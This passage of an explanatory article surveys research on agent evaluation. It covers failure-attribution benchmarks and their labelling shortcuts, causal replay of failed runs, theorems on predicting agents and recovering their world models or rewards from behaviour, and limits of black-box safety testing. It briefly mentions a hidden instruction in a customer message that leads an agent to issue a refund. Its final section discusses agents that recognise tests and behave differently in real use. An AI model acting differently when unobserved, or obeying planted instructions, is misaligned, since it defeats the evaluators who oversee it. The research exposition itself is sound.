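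The labelling rule explains most of this. The researchers labelled the first action that put the correct final state out of reach. If there was no such action, they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. In a larger set of 596 failures, only 66 contained a step that made success impossible. On 38 failures that did contain one, the best position rule was right 44% of the time, about the same as the 43% expected from random guessing.

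Canale and Soulis write that the range of 67% to 96% holds for existing benchmarks, but it comes from only these three sets. On Who&When, a widely used collection of failed runs by teams of agents, Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the first, middle or last step was right at most 12% of the time in its first part and 16% in its second. Position still matters there, because the original Who&When paper's best result in the first part was 9%, worse than always naming the last step. In the second part, always naming the second step gets 26%, half the 52% that the best published method reaches.

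Researchers can also obtain labels by deliberately inserting a mistake into a run, so that its location is known, but the insertion can leave traces that give the mistake away. Xu and Gao (2026) examined one such benchmark, Who&When Pro, in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. For two of the benchmark's agent systems, a simple word-based classifier that read the agent's reasoning one step at a time found 95% to 100% of the inserted mistakes. The classifier never compared a step with the rest of the run, so a high score on these runs doesn't show that a model has understood what went wrong.

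In one of the two systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the mistake in 310 of 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, while GPT-4.1, without such training, scored 59%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the mistake where it was, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, GPT-4.1 lost 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. The trained models' larger losses showed that they had relied on where the reasoning stopped. The ordinary test could not reveal this shortcut, just as it could not reveal that the earlier agent followed the floor instead of the pill.

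Replay makes such shortcuts less useful, because a model gets no credit for naming a step unless it also supplies an action that works there. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step of every run, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. The score stayed well above zero because some agents had stopped before taking a required action, and the model could replace the final step with that action.

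Agreement with other models is also a poor substitute for testing whether a repair works. GPT-6 Astra picked the most commonly named step in 87% of runs, more often than any other model, but ranked only eighth by causal repair.

### Where a repair works and where the failure began

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a successful repair doesn't identify the original cause. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays too much at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 would save the run, and so would paying the right amount at step 40. Researchers who look for a single decisive step define it in ways that give different answers here:

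| Definition | Answer for this run |
|---|---|
| Any step where one better action saves the run (Canale and Soulis) | Steps 5 and 40 both count |
| The earliest step where one corrected action saves the run (Xia and colleagues) | Step 5 |
| The first action that puts the correct result out of reach (Naagarajan and Streif) | Step 40 |
| The latest step where the same agent could still save the run by deciding again (Shah) | The last step at which the agent might still have read the policy or corrected the amount |

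Even the earliest step is hard to identify by replay alone. An analyst could also make the run succeed by having the agent read the policy at step 1, although the agent did nothing wrong there. The analyst has to judge which actions were mistakes before choosing step 5.

Real failures often have several points where a repair works. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 237 conversations in which a model did worse when the user revealed a task bit by bit than when it received the whole task at once. In each replay, they replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and kept the user messages the same. In 151 conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, and in 100 of those, two or more did.

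Some of these improvements are probably luck. Li and colleagues compared each edited replay with the original conversation, which they had selected because it went badly, rather than with an unedited replay. They also tried about six replacements per conversation, so there were several chances for one to succeed. In 60 conversations, they repeated the replacement with the largest effect twice more, and only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

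Any repair that works is enough to rescue a single run, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know the cause, which may not be one of the agent's actions. In the case of the hidden refund instruction, resampling the agent's actions can only identify the decision to refund as a cause. To test the instruction, the analyst has to delete it from the customer's message and let the agent decide again. If the agent then stops issuing the refund, the instruction was also a cause, and the developer may prevent more failures by screening messages than by correcting that one decision.

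## What observed behaviour can prove about untried situations

Replays help explain past failures. To prevent new ones, developers also need to know how an agent will act in untested situations. Agents that act alike in every test may still act differently elsewhere, so any prediction needs an assumption about what stays the same.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out which decisions an observer can rule out, assuming the agent keeps the same world model. In their setting, an agent sees a context c, makes a decision d and receives a utility Y between 0 and 1. Its world model is a structural causal model, and it chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The agent doesn't need to contain the model as a separate component, as long as it acts as if it had one.

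They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that, for every decision, its model gives the same probabilities as the environment where observers have watched it. Observers know these probabilities but not the model's equations.

The new environment differs from the old one by a shift, which replaces one or more equations. The simplest shift is an intervention do(Z = z) that the agent knows about. An observer can rule out a decision d* if some other decision has a higher expected utility in every grounded model after the shift. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if only one remains.

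### Two models of the same patients

In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart. The AI will now treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which treatments work in training, and which would work with the drug according to two possible models.

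| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Works in training | Works with the drug, model 1 | Works with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B | A |
| Success rate of A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Success rate of B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, but an AI with model 1 would choose B for the new patients and an AI with model 2 would choose A. The data can't show which the AI would choose, for the same reason that they can't show what would have happened in a past run if something had been different.

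The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1, because the drug changes nothing for them. For the other 60% of patients, the worst case for B is that A always works and B never does. B's advantage in expected utility is therefore at least

P_B(Z = 1, Y = 1) − P_A(Z = 1, Y = 1) − P_A(Z ≠ 1) = 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

The same calculation for A gives −0.8, so B's advantage is between −0.4 and 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either treatment.

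More generally, suppose a share p of training cases already had the value z under either decision, and the two decisions succeeded in those cases at rates s(d) and s(d*). The observer can rule out d* if

p × [s(d) − s(d*)] > 1 − p

With p = 0.4, no difference in success rates is large enough to rule out A. If 80% of patients had been at level 1, with the same success rates of 100% for B and 50% for A, B's advantage would have been at least 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the observer could have ruled out A. Agents are therefore easier to predict when a shift makes a common condition universal than when it makes a rare one universal.

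The full theorem covers agents that also see a context. Let a(d) be the share of training cases with both c and z, y(d) the average utility in those cases, and b(d) the share without z. The observer can rule out d* if and only if, for some other decision d,

a(d)y(d) / [a(d) + b(d)] > [a(d*)y(d*) + b(d*)] / [a(d*) + b(d*)]

The left side is the lowest expected utility that d could have in a grounded model, and the right side is the highest that d* could have. All cases without z count, because forcing z might have led to context c in any of them.

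This makes rare contexts hard to predict. In the version where 80% of patients are at level 1, suppose the question is about people over 80, who make up a tenth of the patients at each level. The left side for B is 0.08/0.28, or 0.29, and the right side for A is 0.24/0.28, or 0.86, so the observer can no longer rule out A. If the observer knew that blood pressure doesn't affect age in the AI's model, B's guaranteed advantage would return to 0.2.

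### What narrows the range

If the observer and the agent know only that something about Z has changed, but not how, the range is −1 to 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that, in this case, the observer cannot rule out any decision from the agent's earlier behaviour, however much of it there is.

Some data from the new environment can help a little. In a variant of the example, the AI moves to a population where 90% of patients are at level 1 instead of 40%, for unknown reasons. Given this percentage, B's advantage for patients at level 1 is at least −0.55, but its upper limit is still 1.

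Tests that make part of the change can prove more than ordinary data. Suppose a shift fixes two independent features, and each already had its new value in 80% of ordinary cases. When both have their new values, one decision succeeds 100% of the time and the other 50%. Only 64% of ordinary cases are like this, and in the other 36% the first decision might always fail where the second succeeds, so its guaranteed advantage is 0.64 × 0.5 − 0.36 = −0.04. A test that fixes one of the features raises the coverage to 80% and, if the success rates stay the same, the guaranteed advantage to 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.

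Knowledge of the causal structure can settle the question. If nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery, recovery is as likely when blood pressure is forced to level 1 as when it is observed at level 1. B would always work and A would work half the time, so the AI would choose B. However, the AI's model must also exclude such hidden causes, because the AI acts on its model even when the model is wrong.

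### What a robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that does well under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, and that an analyst can recover this model from the agent's choices.

The proof works by finding the point where the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a delivery robot chooses between a yard and a corridor. The yard is worth 1 if dry and 0 if flooded, and the corridor is always worth 0.5. The analyst knows these values but not how a nearby sprinkler affects the yard.

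1. The analyst forces the sprinkler on, and the robot takes the corridor. The chance of a flood, θ, must therefore be above one half.
2. The analyst tells the robot that the sprinkler will be on with probability q, and that otherwise somebody will keep the yard dry. The yard is now worth 1 − qθ on average.
3. The analyst varies q until the robot switches, which happens when 1 − qθ = 0.5. If the switch comes at q = 0.625, then θ = 0.8.

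A similar procedure with the sprinkler forced off might give a flood probability of 0.1, which would show that the sprinkler causes floods. If the analyst leaves the sprinkler alone and gets 0.24, it must normally be on 20% of the time, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The analyst can work this out from the robot's choice of route, even though the sprinkler affects the robot only through flooding.

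The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must do well under every "local" intervention on the environment's variables, and under every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant.
- The agent must know which intervention or mixture applies.
- The analyst must know the list of variables and the utility function.
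- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment.
- The decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine the utility.
- The environment must not be one of the rare, finely tuned cases in which a variable has effects that never change the expected utility.

The condition on the decision's effects excludes most reinforcement learning tasks, because their actions change the state. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extend the result to these tasks in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

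The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the best possible. When regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it. If the robot sometimes chose a route that was up to 0.05 worse than the best, the estimate of θ could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. The analyst could then miss a weak cause, such as a sprinkler that raised the chance of a flood by 2 percentage points.

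An agent can also reveal a model by succeeding at many goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals, with a success rate at most a fraction δ below the best possible. An analyst can recover each transition probability P from such an agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)])

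An analyst can estimate how likely an action is to lead to a particular next state by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Both goals involve taking the action in the same state many times, but one requires the next state to follow at most k times and the other requires it to follow more often. If there are 100 attempts and the agent switches goals at around k = 30, the estimated probability is about 0.3. For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error in the estimate is at most 0.075. An agent that pursues only immediate goals doesn't need a model of these probabilities.

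*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends this result to partly observed environments and to agents that act randomly, provided δ is below one half. Above that limit, an agent could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin and still satisfy the condition, so its choice would reveal nothing.

Reaching many goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with many interventions. If a lamp and a buzzer always come on together, an agent can use them without knowing which one triggers the other, unless somebody disconnects one of them.

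### Why the results are compatible

Bellot and colleagues assume that the analyst has watched the agent in one or a few environments. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent succeeds under every intervention in a very large set, and that the analyst sees what it does under each one. In the medical example, that set includes fixing blood pressure at level 1, so the analyst would see which treatment the AI chooses there and would not need to predict it.

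So the positive theorem doesn't let anyone replace many tests with a few, but it does allow some prediction beyond the tests, because the recovered model also gives the best decisions for other utilities and more complicated interventions. To predict the agent's own decisions in those cases, the analyst still has to assume that the agent will do nearly as well there.

### Different goals, same policy

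These theorems treat the agent's utility as known, or at least closely related to something observers can measure. Observers often have to infer it from behaviour, a problem called inverse reinforcement learning. This is difficult because many reward functions can produce the same policy. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate harmless ambiguity about rewards from ambiguity that experiments can remove. Doubling all rewards, or adding the same constant to each, never changes which policies are optimal, so nobody needs to detect it. Other differences in rewards change the optimal policies only in some environments. In their gridworld, an agent always takes a shortest path to square x, which could mean that only x has a reward or that square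 y on the way also has a smaller one. Moving the walls shows that y does have a reward, and that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the agent discounts by 0.8 per step and stays where it arrives, the reward at y must be at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the reward at x.

If the analyst can set any transition probabilities, they can infer each state's reward from the point at which the agent switches choices, as with the robot's beliefs. The analyst first finds the best and worst states through direct comparisons. The agent then chooses between staying in another state and taking a gamble that leads to the best or the worst one. If it switches to the gamble when the chance of the best state reaches 30%, the other state's reward is 30% of the way from the worst reward to the best. One experiment can include many such choices, so the number of experiments grows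 only with the logarithm of the number of states.

A reward learned in a single environment can be badly wrong in another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves this for rewards that depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two outcomes have the same average as rewards of −10 and 12, so both pairs produce the same policy. If the action always leads to state 1 in a new environment, it is worth 1 under the first pair and −10 under the second. To tell the pairs apart, an analyst has to change how often each outcome follows the action.

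*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observing an agent's behaviour in two environments determines its reward up to a constant, if its objective also rewards randomness and the environments have suitably different transition probabilities or discount rates. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test of whether the environments differ enough. It also shows that the observed data can sometimes be enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment even when they don't determine the reward.

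Observers who know neither the agent's goals nor its beliefs have a harder problem. The robot's switch at q = 0.625 fits a flood probability of 0.8 and a corridor worth 0.5, but it also fits a flood probability of 0.64 and a corridor worth 0.6. The analyst can find out which explanation is right by flooding the yard directly with known odds. The robot's beliefs about the sprinkler then make no difference, so the analyst can work out the corridor's value from the point at which the robot switches.

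### Objections to the assumptions

Real agents make mistakes, and their world models may be inaccurate. Bellot and colleagues' theory can allow for both, but its ranges then become even wider. To allow for mistakes, they rule out a decision only if another is better by some margin. For inaccurate models, they let the AI's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation distance. In the medical example, this lowers the guaranteed advantages from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They estimated the lowered values by random sampling, which can miss the worst case, and the formula itself gives −0.6 and −0.9. If the AI pursues a proxy for recovery that is present in at least 90% of recoveries, the guaranteed advantages are −0.64 and −0.82.

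Recovering a model can also work when the conditions fail. Richens, Abel and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the error bound guaranteed nothing, yet the average error in the recovered model was low. The result is encouraging, but the environment was small and artificial. The 2024 theorem guarantees nothing about agents like those whose Atari scores collapsed after small changes to the game, but they may still have learned part of a causal model.

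The forum post *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* raises a second objection, that the theorem concerns only behaviour. An analyst can reconstruct a model from the agent's choices, but the agent may not use one internally. Richens and colleagues accept this point about their own theorem. The objection matters little for predicting decisions within the theorem's conditions, but testing how the agent reaches those decisions would require evidence such as the effects of editing its activations.

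Another objection in the post is that the theorem assumes the agent knows of each intervention directly, whereas a real agent has to detect changes through its senses. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to an unknown change is harder than adapting to a known one, so it requires at least the same knowledge. This defends their claim about what robust agents must know, but an analyst still can't use the recovery procedure without a way to inform the agent of each intervention.

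The hardest case is an agent that can tell tests from real use. "This is not a test" is then a condition that never occurs in the test data, so p = 0 and the range runs from −1 to 1. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a world model: if an agent's behaviour depends on a hidden condition that hardly ever occurs in tests, test inputs and outputs can't give a reliable estimate of the risk in real use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a finite set of tests can't uniquely identify an agent's goals if the agent adapts to being tested. To narrow the range, an analyst has to include tests that the agent can't recognise, or justify the assumption that recognising a test doesn't change what it does.
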